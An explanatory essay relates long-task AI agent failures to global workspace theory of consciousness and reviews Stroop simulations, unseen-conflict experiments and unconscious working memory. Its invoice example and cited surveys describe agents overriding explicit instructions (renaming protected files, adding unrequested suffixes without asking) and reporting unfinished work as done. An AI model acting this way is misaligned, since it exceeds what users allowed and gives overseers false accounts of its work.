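# Error compounding in long AI agent tasks and global workspace accounts of executive control

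## Workspace theory, executive control and AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool, reads the result, and picks its next step based on that result. Companies give agents tasks that take hundreds of these steps, and agents sometimes fail at these tasks even when they can do each step without trouble. Proponents of global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness from psychology and neuroscience, hold that information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared store and the store passes it on to many specialised processes. Some also hold that people need this store to keep a goal in mind over time and to override habit. An agent that forgets its task and keeps repeating the same actions therefore seems, at first sight, to lack a workspace.

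Suppose a firm asks an agent to rename 60 scanned invoices by date and supplier, to leave invoices from 2024 unchanged, and to stop and ask before giving two files the same name. Each step takes one look at a page and one command. The agent renames 22 files correctly. File 23 would get the same name as file 9, so the agent adds "-2" and continues. File 31 dates from 2024, but the agent renames it like the previous thirty. At the end, several files have suffixes that nobody asked for, and the agent reports that the job is done, although it could have quoted its instructions word for word at any point. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists similar failures in real agents, including losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished software patch complete, and drifting from the assigned goal.

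A run is the whole attempt, from instruction to final report. The model's context is the text it can read at a given moment, including its own earlier outputs, so it can read the "-2" from file 23 when it comes to file 24. Many agents now use thinking models, which are trained to write out reasoning before they answer.

Compounding errors can explain some failures on long tasks without any appeal to psychology. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) attributes failures on simple but long tasks to execution rather than reasoning, and finds that a constant error rate does not account for all of them. Workspace theory might help explain the rest.

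### The theory and its neuronal version

The psychologist Bernard Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, described the brain as a set of specialised processors that recognise faces, parse sentences or move fingers. They work quickly, unconsciously and in parallel, and compete to place a message in a global workspace, a memory with very little capacity. The winning message is broadcast to all the other processors, and in his theory the person is conscious of that message. The idea has roots in artificial intelligence. In *The conscious access hypothesis*, Baars credits Allen Newell and his co-workers, who had shown that specialised programs sharing a workspace could solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

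Baars illustrates this with mental arithmetic. Someone multiplying 12 by 24 is conscious of the problem, then "2 × 24", then 48, then 240, and finally 288, but not of how 48 arrived or how the next subgoal came up. Each conscious item goes out to the processors, one of them produces a result, and that result becomes the next conscious item. The process is slow because messages meant for the whole system have to go one at a time, but it lets processors that have never worked together combine on a problem that none of them has handled before.

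Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache developed a neural version of workspace theory. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) reviews their version, in which the workspace is a network of neurons with long axons, spread through the brain and especially dense in the prefrontal cortex. A stimulus first sends a wave of activity up through the sensory areas, whether or not the person consciously sees it. What happens about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus depends on whether the person sees it. If they do, activity rises sharply, feeds back on itself and spreads, while workspace neurons that code for anything else fall silent, a process called "ignition". If they don't, the wave dies down. After ignition, feedback loops can keep the content active when the stimulus is gone, which is the property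 that matters most for holding a goal.

The narrowness that Baars described also shows up in behaviour. People absorbed in one task can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. When two tasks come too close together, the response to the second is delayed by hundreds of milliseconds.

Workspace theorists disagree about whether entry to the workspace is all-or-nothing. Dehaene holds that it is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett preferred to talk of "fame in the brain", which comes in degrees, so a representation might influence some processes and not others. The difference matters for machines because partial sharing may well be normal in them.

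Mashour and colleagues acknowledge that unseen stimuli can also leave activity that lasts for seconds, long enough to count as working memory. This is awkward for the workspace account. Dehaene described one such experiment in a lecture at the Collège de France (2026). A dot flashes at one of 24 places, a mask follows, and after a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds the participant reports where the dot was and how well they saw it. The experimenters set the mask so that about half the dots went unseen, and they used the results to build a theory of working memory without consciousness. Holding information for a few seconds therefore probably does not require the workspace, though keeping a goal in control of behaviour still might.

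### Access, experience and self-monitoring

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two senses of "conscious". Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the way a toothache feels. Access consciousness is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action. Executive control concerns access, so finding a workspace in an agent would leave open whether the agent feels anything.

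Researchers disagree about whether a global workspace would be enough to make an AI agent conscious. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, proposed that people experience the global availability of information as a conscious state. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they suspect that people who think consciousness requires something more are often dualists without admitting it. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, answers that evidence from humans, or even from all vertebrates, could not show that the theory holds for every possible kind of system. This disagreement is separate from whether a workspace helps an agent complete long tasks.

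In 2017, Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider divided the functional side again, into global availability (C1) and self-monitoring (C2). C1 is the ability to select a piece of information and make it usable throughout the system. C2 is the ability to gather and reason with information about oneself, including one's errors and the limits of one's knowledge. A system could have C1 without C2. In the invoice run, C1 would let the rule about 2024 reach the process that issues the rename command, and C2 would let the agent notice that the "-2" had broken a rule.

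### What conscious access does for control

Executive control is the set of processes that keep behaviour directed at a goal despite habit and distraction. These processes include goal maintenance, which keeps a goal active so that it continues to steer behaviour, and conflict monitoring, which detects competition between incompatible responses and then increases control. Psychologists often study both with the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in green, although the habit of reading favours the wrong answer.

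Dehaene and Naccache make the strongest claims. In 2001 they listed three things that require consciousness: holding information for a durable period, combining operations in a new way, and starting an intentional act spontaneously. Their 2026 commentary is more specific about delay. They write that people and animals can learn without awareness that one stimulus signals another if the two overlap in time, but that this learning requires conscious access if a gap of a second or two separates them. They also tie conscious access to acting against an automatic response, as in tasks where a participant must avoid the answer that a cue has just made easiest to give.

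When a person presses the wrong button, frontal brain areas produce a characteristic response. According to Mashour and colleagues, this happens only if the person consciously saw the stimulus that led to the mistake. They take this to mean that the brain compares the action with a conscious intention.

Conflict monitoring is less closely tied to the theory. In the 1998 computer simulation of the Stroop task by Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Changeux, workspace activity rose during effortful performance and after errors. This suggests that conflict activates the workspace, but leaves open what detects the conflict.

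Baars makes the weaker claim that making an error conscious lets many unconscious rule systems inspect it, interrupt, and help repair it. The workspace does not direct these systems. It resembles a television station, which a government can use but which can also run without one.

### Where Baars puts goals

In Baars's book, goals mostly sit outside the workspace. He calls them "goal contexts", or intentions, which are different from the context that a language model reads. In his glossary, a goal context shapes what becomes conscious "without itself being conscious".

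His main illustration is the word on the tip of the tongue. A person trying to remember a name knows at once that a suggested name is wrong, so they must have some representation of the right one. That representation also crowds out other thoughts, but it has no sound or appearance. A goal-image does become conscious. This is a brief mental picture of the state to be reached, and it recruits the subgoals and movements needed to get there.

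Baars kept to this arrangement. The diagram in *How conscious experience and working memory interact* (Baars and Franklin, 2003) places "reportable goals" inside the workspace and executive functions outside it, among the unconscious processes. The abstract of Baars's *Attention, self, and conscious self-monitoring* states more directly that the upper levels of the hierarchy of contexts provide continuity as events change, and that contexts are unconscious by definition. Schwitzgebel gives the everyday example of a speaker whose wish to impress colleagues may shape a whole talk without being on the speaker's mind from moment to moment.

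This considerably weakens the claim that people hold their goals in the workspace, without refuting it entirely. For Baars, a conscious event sets up the goal context, an obstacle has to become conscious to recruit help, and a goal context that loses the competition for the workspace drops away. On this account, a system without a workspace should struggle to take up a new goal or rescue one that has run into difficulty, but it might keep a goal going while nothing gets in the way. On Dehaene and Naccache's account, it should struggle to keep the goal at all once there is a gap to bridge. In the invoice run, Baars would expect trouble at file 23, where an obstacle turns up, while Dehaene and Naccache would expect it at any point after the instruction has receded.

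### Four predictions

Taken in the stronger form, these claims imply four things about a system that has competent parts and no workspace.

1. It loses its goal over delay and distraction, while its single steps stay good.
2. Habit, or the pattern of its recent steps, wins over the instruction when the two conflict.
3. Its own errors go unnoticed, or they register somewhere and change nothing in what it does next.
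4. Adding a workspace repairs these failures, and removing a workspace produces them.

Agents also lose goals. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal through actions that may each be reasonable locally, as when an agent assigned to check results rejects ones that already meet the goal. But "delay" means something different for a language model. Dehaene and Naccache point out that all past text in the context is equally available to the model's attention, however far back it lies. An instruction that remains in the context does not fade as a human memory does, but its influence on behaviour weakens. The nearest human condition is goal neglect, in which a person fails to act on a goal they can still state. People have conscious access to goals they can state, so a missing workspace is a poor explanation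 for goal neglect. For the same reason, it is a poor explanation for an agent that recites its instructions while breaking them.

Language models often give the habitual response on tests borrowed from psychology, even when it is wrong. In *CogBattery* (2026), models' accuracy on Stroop items fell from 93% when word and colour agreed to 56% when they conflicted, while people's fell from 98% to 93%. On the conflicting items, models answered with the word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found a similar drop when models had to respond to a central letter and ignore its neighbours. Their scores were near-perfect when the letters agreed and roughly 40 to 60% when they did not. In CogBattery's group of nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the gap between models and people shrank to 9 percentage points, and only four of the models showed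 it. Either larger models develop something like a workspace during training, or resisting the word does not require one.

The third prediction does not distinguish between two faults. An agent may lack self-monitoring and never notice its mistake, or it may notice the mistake and carry on because the information is not broadcast to the process that chooses the next action. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck" in which most agent designs have limited ability to detect an early error and roll it back, so the error spreads through the rest of the run. Either fault could explain this, and distinguishing them requires a test that measures noticing an error separately from correcting it.

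Only the fourth prediction is about causes. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) shows how to test such a prediction by shrinking an artificial agent's workspace and checking whether its broadcast and its accuracy on multi-step tasks fall together. This test needs a system whose workspace the experimenter can find. Ordinary language models may have one, since researchers at Anthropic reported a candidate, which they named the J-space, in the company's model Claude in 2026.

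### Likeness and shared cause

Hardly anyone has directly compared agent failures with workspace theory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on the field, calls work on consciousness and agents together "sparse". Shang's *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) comes closest. It attributes the stagnation and deadlock of multi-agent systems in long runs to static memory pools and passive message passing, and proposes a central broadcast hub as the remedy. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) borrows competition and broadcast to monitor the health of an agent's tools, but it uses them as an engineering pattern and makes no claim about cognition. The comparison therefore mostly draws on two separate literatures, one on why agents fail and one on what consciousness does for people.

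The few writers on the subject disagree about whether agents lack a workspace. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a 2024 argument by Simon Goldstein and a co-author that language agents with memory, planning and reflection modules around a shared buffer already come close to having one. If that is right, such agents fail even though they have a workspace. Shang would presumably reply that a memory modules can consult is different from one that broadcasts to them. Shang's position fits the theory's definitions better, but not by enough to settle the matter.

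Other accounts explain the same behaviour without a workspace. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) treats goal drift as a failure of feedback regulation, like a thermostat that no longer holds its temperature, and prescribes one control loop to maintain the goal and a slower one to revise it. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) compares agents to patients with prefrontal damage, who are fluent and knowledgeable but cannot carry out a plan of several steps. These patients can report a great deal, and so have conscious access to it, which suggests that executive control can break down while much of conscious access survives. A workspace theorist can fairly answer that the prefrontal cortex is part of the workspace, but the symptoms alone do not settle the question.

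In *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025), researchers gave three models the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player works out a hidden sorting rule and has to drop it when it changes. When the researchers told the models to play someone with impaired goal maintenance or impaired inhibition, their errors came to resemble those of patients with damage to different parts of the prefrontal cortex, even though only the prompt had changed. The researchers caution that the underlying mechanisms may differ.

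Even removing a part of a network can show that the part is needed without showing what it does. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) considers a network with two modules, one that stores who holds each object and one that stores where each person is. The network answers correctly when asked where the football is, but fails if the experimenter cuts the channel between the modules. That result is consistent with a workspace in which the second module receives the holder's name and looks up that person's location in its own memory. It is equally consistent with a channel that carries a finished answer for the second module to repeat.

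To test whether a module repeats a finished answer or combines a message with its own memory, He and Wu swap in a message from a different input. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is at the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the swap, when asked where the football is, a module that ignores the message answers "room", one that repeats a finished answer says "kitchen", and one that combines the message with its own memory says "hospital". In their small language model with a built-in workspace, the answer matched the combining pattern in 97% of cases. Two other models that differed only in their training data had the same accuracy and the same response to a cut channel, but one was repeating and the other was combining. When He and Wu gave a network a second route between its modules, silencing the workspace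 made it look almost unnecessary, although the swap showed that the network was using it. An ablation can therefore make a channel that only forwards answers look like a working workspace, and it can also miss a workspace that the network uses.

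## The Stroop task: a model of conscious control and experiments with unseen conflict

In one trial of the Stroop task, the word "blue" appears on a screen in green letters, and the participant has to say "green". The word and the colour each have a learned route to speech. Adults read words far more often than they name colours, so the word's route is stronger and "blue" begins to form first. The participant has to hold it back and give the weaker response. People usually manage this, but they take longer and make more mistakes than when the word "green" appears in green. Psychologists call this difference in response time or errors interference.

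A participant who says "blue" can see the ink and could repeat the instruction, but does not follow it, much as the invoice agent did not follow the rule about 2024 at file 31. *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux, 1998) simulated the Stroop task with a small network to show how a workspace could help an instruction override a habit.

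### A network that learns to ignore the word

The specialised processors in the simulation are very simple units. Four stand for colour words, four for ink colours and four for spoken names. Each word unit and each ink unit connects directly to the matching name unit, and the connections from words are stronger. The name units inhibit one another, so whichever becomes active fastest suppresses the others. Without input from the rest of the network, these processors read the word rather than name the ink colour.

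The workspace units sit above the processors. They connect densely with one another and, in random patches, with the processors. Earlier models of the Stroop task contained units wired in advance to represent the rule "attend to the ink". This model has no such units, so it has to find a workspace pattern that represents the rule.

The workspace does not send an answer down to the processors. It changes how strongly each processor responds to its own input. If A is the input a processor receives from below or beside it, and D is what it receives from the workspace, then

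activity = sigmoid(A × F(D))

where the sigmoid squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and F runs from 0 to 2. With no message from the workspace, F equals 1 and the processor works normally. A strongly positive message nearly doubles the weight of the input, and a strongly negative one removes it. A faint ink signal can therefore beat a strong word signal without any new connection between ink and name.

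Two further signals control the workspace. Reward comes from outside the network and is +1 after a correct response and −1 after a wrong one. Vigilance is a general level of arousal that turns all workspace activity up or down. It falls by a tenth of its value after each correct response and rises by half the gap to its maximum of 1 after each error. Ten correct responses in a row lower it from 1 to about 0.35, and a single error then raises it to about 0.67.

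Reward also acts inside the workspace. After an error, the connections between workspace units that were active together temporarily lose half their strength, so the pattern that produced the wrong answer tends to break down and a different one replaces it. Reward also changes the direct connections among the processors, but more slowly, and this is how the network forms new habits.

### Routine, effort and error

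On a routine trial, such as naming a patch of colour with no word present, the processors can handle the task without the workspace. Vigilance and workspace activity drop, with no loss of accuracy. The same happens when the network has to read a word printed in a conflicting ink, because the habitual response is still the right one. In this simulation, the workspace becomes active when the network fails, not simply when its inputs conflict.

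In the run that Dehaene and his co-authors describe in most detail, the rule changes without warning after trial 20, and the network has to name the ink color. It keeps reading the word and makes a series of errors. Negative reward raises vigilance, and the workspace suddenly becomes active in one pattern after another. This search lasts about 30 trials. The network then settles on a pattern that amplifies the ink units, suppresses the word units and sustains itself between trials. With different random wiring, the search took from 5 to 50 trials but always ended in a pattern of this kind.

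From then on the workspace stays active even on occasional trials where word and ink agree, because it is holding a rule that applies whatever the next stimulus is. A string of correct answers gradually lowers vigilance. If the workspace pattern lapses, the network immediately reads the word instead of naming the ink, and the error brings the workspace back at full strength. Meanwhile the slow changes in the processors strengthen the route from ink to name, until the network can name the ink without workspace activity.

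Dehaene and colleagues used this course of events to derive predictions for brain imaging. Areas rich in workspace neurons should be inactive during routine tasks and become active suddenly when a new task arrives. Their activity should vary during learning, hold steady while the task still takes effort, fade with practice and return sharply after an error. It should also persist through a delay. In the simulation, even plain colour naming, which otherwise doesn't need the workspace, requires it if the colour disappears and the response must be delayed. Two frontal regions, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, fit this profile well. However, most of the imaging results the paper cites for them had already been published, so the fit is less impressive than a successful forecast would have been.

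The simulation demonstrates that a workspace could provide the control the task requires, but not that people need conscious access to exercise that control. The paper claims only that intense workspace activity "might be associated with" a feeling of effort. The network perseverates even though it has a workspace, because the workspace is idle when the rule changes, so perseveration in an agent is not by itself a sign that a workspace is missing. The network also receives feedback after every trial on whether it was right, whereas nobody tells the invoice agent that it was wrong about file 31.

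### Conflict that nobody sees

People often adjust without being told they were wrong, so the brain must have some way to detect problems. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, a review by Questienne, van Dijck and Gevers (2021), describes the leading account, conflict-monitoring theory. In this theory, when a Stroop trial has a conflicting word, the anterior cingulate cortex detects the competition between the two responses and signals the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which gives more weight to the relevant information on the next trial.

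The main behavioural evidence is conflict adaptation, also called the Gratton effect, in which interference is smaller just after a conflict trial than just after a trial without conflict. Some of the effect comes from repetition, since a trial that resembles the previous one is easier. But according to Questienne and colleagues, the effect remains when experimenters control for repetition and for learned pairings of words with colours.

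Conflict-monitoring theory leaves open whether a person must be aware of the conflict, but workspace theory requires awareness. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) predicted that top-down control would never adjust from one trial to the next in response to something a person had not consciously perceived (quoted in Kunde, Reuss and Kiesel, 2012, *Consciousness and cognitive control*). A single reliable case of adaptation to unseen conflict would refute this prediction.

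To create unseen conflict, experimenters flash a stimulus called a prime just before the target, the stimulus that participants have to respond to. In Wilfried Kunde's 2003 experiment, both were arrows, and participants reported which way the target pointed. The prime fit inside the outline of the target, so the target masked it, and people did not see the prime if it appeared only very briefly. They were still slower and less accurate when the unseen prime pointed the opposite way from the target.

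Kunde then looked at interference on the next trial. It shrank after a visible conflicting prime, even if the new prime was invisible, but did not change after an invisible conflicting prime. Awareness seemed necessary to trigger the adjustment, but the adjustment also reduced interference from primes the person could not see.

Other laboratories also found adaptation only after visible primes. Greenwald, Abrams and Draine had reported this in 1996. Kunde had made his primes visible by showing them for longer, which might also have made the conflict larger. Frings and Wentura avoided this problem in 2008 by keeping the timing constant, so that seen and unseen primes produced almost equal interference. Adaptation still followed only the seen primes. In *No conflict control in the absence of awareness* (2011), Ansorge, Fuchs and colleagues asked participants after every trial whether they thought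 the prime had conflicted with the target. Kunde and colleagues report that when the prime was invisible, there was no adaptation even after trials on which participants had guessed correctly.

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Unconsciously Triggered Conflict Adaptation* (van Gaal, Lamme and Ridderinkhof, 2010). Van Gaal's group suspected that Kunde's procedure had let the weak trace of an unseen prime fade. In his experiment, a click came 750 milliseconds before each trial and more than two seconds separated the trials, so participants could let their attention lapse between them. Van Gaal's group removed the click and cut the interval to about 1.2 to 1.5 seconds. Their primes lasted 14 milliseconds (hidden) or 129 milliseconds (visible), and each participant did 640 trials. They analysed data from the 42 of 58 volunteers who did no better than chance when asked which way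 the hidden arrows pointed.

This time, adaptation also followed unseen conflict. *Comparing Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Adaptation* (Desender, Van Lierde and Van den Bussche, 2013) then repeated the finding with digits. Participants pressed one key for "1" and another for "9", after a prime that was a 1, a 9 or a neutral X. The prime always lasted 33 milliseconds and the target followed 67 milliseconds later, with either a mask or a blank screen in between, so timing could not explain any difference between masked and unmasked trials. The masked trials came first, and nobody told the participants about the primes until those trials were over. The analysis included 56 of the 65 students.

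The table gives interference in milliseconds, worked out from the mean response times in both papers.

| Experiment | Previous prime | Current prime | Interference after a matching trial | Interference after a conflict trial | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Gaal and colleagues | unseen | unseen | 43 | 34 | 9 |
| van Gaal and colleagues | unseen | seen | 129 | 109 | 20 |
| van Gaal and colleagues | seen | unseen | 32 | 13 | 19 |
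| van Gaal and colleagues | seen | seen | 115 | 67 | 48 |
| Desender and colleagues | unseen | unseen | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Desender and colleagues | seen | seen | 109 | 83 | 26 |

In van Gaal's data, seeing the conflict roughly doubled the adjustment, and the difference is clearer in the error rates. On trials with a visible conflicting prime, participants made errors 27.4% of the time after a visible matching prime and 12.5% after a visible conflicting one. When the earlier prime was hidden, the rates were 33.8% and 28.3%. Unseen conflict therefore improved control, but it prevented far fewer errors than visible conflict did.

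The comparison between seen and unseen conflict in Desender's experiment is harder to interpret. The reduction in interference was larger for seen conflict (26 against 12 milliseconds, a difference that just missed statistical significance), but seen conflict also produced five times as much interference. As a share of the interference, the reduction was larger for unseen conflict. Interference was about the same after trials with neutral primes as after matching trials, so the change in behaviour came from the conflict trials.

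### How unseen was it?

Both results depend on participants not having seen the primes, and van Gaal's visibility test was short. It included 40 hidden primes per person, and a participant needed about 26 correct answers to count as seeing them. Someone who saw one prime in five and guessed the rest would average 24 correct answers, too few to be excluded. As a group, the 42 participants got 54.8% right, slightly but significantly better than chance.

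Van Gaal and colleagues answered this in two ways. The size of a person's adaptation was unrelated to how well they detected the primes, and the 21 poorest detectors, who averaged 50.1%, still adapted. This supports their case, but selecting the lowest scorers on a short, noisy test makes any group look less aware of the primes than it is. The researchers also found similar adaptation whether or not the stimulus and response repeated from the previous trial, but concede that a task with only two responses cannot fully exclude repetition effects.

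Publication bias may also skew the record. Kunde and colleagues point out that control without awareness makes an exciting paper, while failures to find it may end up in minor journals or go unpublished. Their warning is fair, although Kunde, the only one of them who also co-wrote the 2011 paper with the negative result, had an earlier finding of his own to defend.

A more interesting defense of workspace theory is that participants may have missed the prime but noticed its effects. Questienne and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged whether an unseen prime had matched the target. They were told to go by a slow response, a near-mistake or a vague sense that something was off, and they did better than chance. In another experiment, people rated conflict trials as more difficult without seeing what made them so. If people are conscious of the difficulty, then the difficulty,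 rather than the conflict itself, could enter the workspace and trigger the adjustment, which would fit the theory. The theory requires only that people can report the difficulty and act on it, whatever it feels like. The review leaves open whether this sense of difficulty causes the adaptation.

This defense makes the theory harder to test, because if any reportable side effect of a stimulus is enough, it is very hard to find a case of control that the theory rules out. Machines could also meet the theory's requirements more easily. An agent would only need to register that the current step is going badly and pass that on, without knowing which earlier step went wrong.

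### Weak effects, or effects of a different kind

Workspace theorists now mostly accept the experimental results but dispute their importance. Dehaene (2026), in *Bref historique des recherches sur la conscience*, a lecture at the Collège de France, grants that unseen stimuli can influence conflict adaptation, response stopping and task switching. He calls the effects "minuscule" and attributes them to a small, brief activation of the prefrontal cortex that fails to ignite. He also distinguishes two kinds of control. There is good evidence that a conscious instruction can steer how the brain processes an unseen stimulus, but workspace theory rules out an unseen stimulus setting up control over its own processing.

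Some of these effects are larger than "minuscule" implies. Kunde and colleagues review experiments with masked versions of signals that tell people what to do. An unseen cue makes it easier to prepare the task it stands for, and when participants can choose freely between two tasks, they tend to choose the cued one. Unseen stop signals slow responses and occasionally prevent them. But participants in these experiments had practised with visible versions of the same signals. They had consciously formed a plan such as "if this shape appears, stop", and the masked shape only had to trigger it.

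Results are much weaker when participants have to work out what to do from earlier trials. In one experiment, the colour of a frame signalled how likely conflict was, with conflict on 80% of trials for one colour and 20% for the other. With visible primes, interference was 54 milliseconds in the low-conflict frame and 32 in the high-conflict frame, so participants had learned to discount the primes where they were usually misleading. Hidden primes caused about as much interference overall, but it did not differ between the frames in this way. Kunde and colleagues suggest that only conscious traces may be strong enough to last from trial to trial and add up. One study found that people adapted to the frequency of hidden conflict, but the researchers thought participants had noticed their own error rate rising.

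Long agent tasks are more like the frame experiment than the stop-signal experiment. The invoice agent sees no shape on the screen when an exception applies to the next file, so it has to connect a date on the page with a sentence it read thirty files earlier.

Horga and Maia (2012), in *Conscious and unconscious processes in cognitive control*, offer a simpler reading of the masking results. They propose that conscious and unconscious control use the same brain regions and largely the same computations, but differ in the quality of the representation, meaning how strong, stable, distinct and long-lasting the neural activity is. On this view, a masked arrow produces a weaker version of the activity that a visible arrow produces, and so has a weaker version of the same effects. This would explain the pattern in van Gaal's data.

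Horga and Maia also identify a gap in all these experiments. Masked primes can show that unseen conflict is enough to trigger an adjustment, but they don't show what happens in ordinary Stroop trials, where people see the word and the ink clearly but may not realize that they are concentrating harder than they were a moment ago. To find out, Horga and Maia would ask participants during a normal task what they know about the recent run of conflict and what strategy they are using, then check whether that knowledge predicts how much they adjust.

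Jiang, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing the Neural Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Control*, used brain imaging to look for regions that respond to both seen and unseen conflict. Twenty-four students saw a colour word for either 33 or 167 milliseconds between masks, then a coloured patch, and pressed one key if the patch was red or yellow and another if it was blue or green. When later asked to identify the 33-millisecond words, they were right 26.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Interference was 53 milliseconds for seen words and 11 for unseen ones. In the medial frontal cortex, which includes the anterior cingulate, 68 of the 77 small volumes of tissue that responded to unseen conflict also responded to seen conflict.

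That seems to support Horga and Maia, but the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is thought to apply the control, showed a response to unseen conflict only when the researchers relaxed their statistical threshold. The result is therefore also consistent with a workspace account in which unseen conflict reaches the detector and mostly stops there. The experiment also measured only interference on the current trial, not adaptation on the next.

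The two views differ more clearly on whether there is a threshold. On Horga and Maia's view, a weaker representation should do the same things less well, whereas on Dehaene's it should be unable to do some things at all until it ignites. In *Profondeur et limites du traitement non-conscient*, another of the lectures, Dehaene (2026) lists what he still thinks requires consciousness: combining several pieces of information, keeping one stable long enough to reflect on it, passing it through a chain of operations, and monitoring one's own behaviour.

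The list is more modest than it would once have been, because unconscious processing has repeatedly proved deeper than expected. The brain's response to a mismatched word changes when an unseen "not" or "very" comes before the phrase, so the brain can combine at least three words without awareness. In a study of longer sequences, participants read a sentence and judged its last word, a verb that did or did not fit the subject. When the whole sentence was visible, a misfit produced a brain response however many adverbs separated the subject and verb. When the middle of the sentence, including the subject, was masked, the response appeared only if at most one word separated them, a gap of 400 milliseconds or less. Dehaene tentatively concludes that unseen information decays before the brain can integrate it.

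Recordings from monkeys give the threshold more direct support. In work that Dehaene presented before publication, Hao Zhou, Dehaene, Liping Wang and colleagues flashed two masked locations for 17 milliseconds each, varying their contrast, and the monkeys had to reproduce the sequence. One pattern of prefrontal activity rose steadily with contrast. But the patterns that store the locations in memory encoded the location fully on correct trials and carried no information from the stimulus on errors, which is hard to reconcile with a purely graded account. However, the monkeys could not describe what they saw, and Dehaene is unsure whether the early, graded activity is unconscious or a fleeting, vague impression.

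### Remembering what one did not see

Workspace theory is most relevant to agents in its account of goal maintenance, which is also the part that human evidence has changed most. In 2011 David Soto and colleagues reported that, after delays of 2 to 5 seconds, people did better than chance on a memory test for stimuli they said they had not seen. This should not happen if information can enter working memory only through conscious access.

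Dehaene's group confirmed the effect in the flashed-dot experiment, which Dehaene (2026) reviews in *Relation entre conscience et mémoire de travail*. Participants placed unseen dots much more accurately than chance, even when a distracting stimulus appeared in the interval, and even while they were holding five digits in mind. They remembered unseen dots less precisely than seen ones.

This result had two obvious alternative explanations. Participants might have seen some dots and labelled them "unseen" by mistake, or they might have made a quick guess when the dot appeared and then consciously remembered the guess. The researchers tested both using recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. When people hold something in mind consciously, the power of the brain's alpha and beta rhythms falls and stays low. That sign was missing on unseen trials, including those the participant went on to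 answer correctly, which counts against mislabelling. If people had been remembering an early guess, their brain activity should have revealed the location they were about to choose throughout the delay, on wrong answers as well as right ones. It did not, except perhaps on a minority of trials.

Dehaene favours the idea that neurons can store a memory without firing. On this account, a burst of activity briefly strengthens the connections among the neurons involved, and after the activity stops, a later signal can revive it through those connections. A 2024 study by Matthew Panichello and colleagues supports this in monkeys. They recorded hundreds of prefrontal neurons at once while the animals remembered a location for about a second and a half. On single trials, the activity switched between "on" periods, when the location was readable, and "off" periods, when it was not. Averaging over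 many trials had made this look like steady firing. The strength of connections between pairs of neurons also changed with the remembered location.

These gaps occur in ordinary memory for things the animal has clearly seen. Dehaene accepts that, in people too, something seen consciously can go dormant and become unconscious during a long delay, then come back later. This contradicts Dehaene and Naccache's 2001 claim that durable maintenance requires consciousness, at least for maintenance over a few seconds. The revised theory is closer to that of Baars, who had always let goals persist outside the workspace.

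Dehaene still claims that people cannot work on a dormant memory. In a 2019 experiment by Darinka Trübutschek and colleagues, a letter appeared during the delay to indicate whether participants should report the dot's position as it was or rotate it by 120 degrees in a given direction. People did better than chance on unseen dots even when they had to rotate the position. After the letter appeared, alpha and beta power fell sharply on both seen and unseen trials, and the position to be rotated became readable from the recordings and then moved round to the answer. Dehaene concludes that people retrieved the unseen location, or a guess at it, into the workspace and rotated it there, rather than manipulating it unconsciously.

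The argument relies on the brain rhythm as a marker of conscious access. A sceptic could say that the same fall in power reflects the effort of a hard task, and point out that power fell even further on unseen trials than on seen ones. The recorded positions are better evidence, because they show an almost undetectable representation becoming active when the participant had to use it. Even if one doubts that this activity was conscious, the representation was in a different state when it was stored than when it was used.

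### What can fairly be tested on agents

All these experiments hid one stimulus from people who had a working workspace with a conscious instruction in it, so they show what an unseen item can do in such a system. An agent with no workspace would be in a different situation and presumably worse off, because nothing in it could serve as the conscious instruction that lets a masked stop signal work. The human results therefore cannot prove what such an agent would do, but they narrow the predictions that workspace theory can support.

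The prediction that a system without a workspace loses its goal over a delay needs the largest correction. In people, simply retaining information across a short gap no longer counts as evidence for or against a workspace. The fairer test is whether the agent can apply an instruction it has not used for a while when doing so takes some work, such as handling an exception, changing the order of steps, or computing a total that depends on an earlier result. If the agent in the invoice run recognised at file 31 that the rule about 2024 applied, and broke off a routine that had worked thirty times, that would be evidence of the kind of control that still seems to depend on the workspace.

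The prediction about habit fares better. Unseen conflict does reduce the pull of a habitual response, but only modestly, and for little more than a second in the experiments that found the effect. None of the experiments shows people dropping a practised rule and constructing a new one in response to events they never noticed. The 1998 network needed its workspace to make that kind of rule change. An agent could therefore shift its behaviour slightly after a conflict without having a workspace. If it found a new approach after its old one stopped working, and then kept to it, that would count seriously against the claim that it has no workspace, unless it had practised that same switch in training.

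Unnoticed errors are a harder case. Unseen conflict can alter the next response, so an agent might adjust slightly after a mistake that it never reports. A test therefore has to look at what the agent does next as well as what it writes about the mistake. In these experiments, the adjustments lasted from one trial to the next, and people learned from the frequency of conflict only when they could see it. A test for a missing workspace therefore has to run long enough to show whether errors accumulate over many steps.

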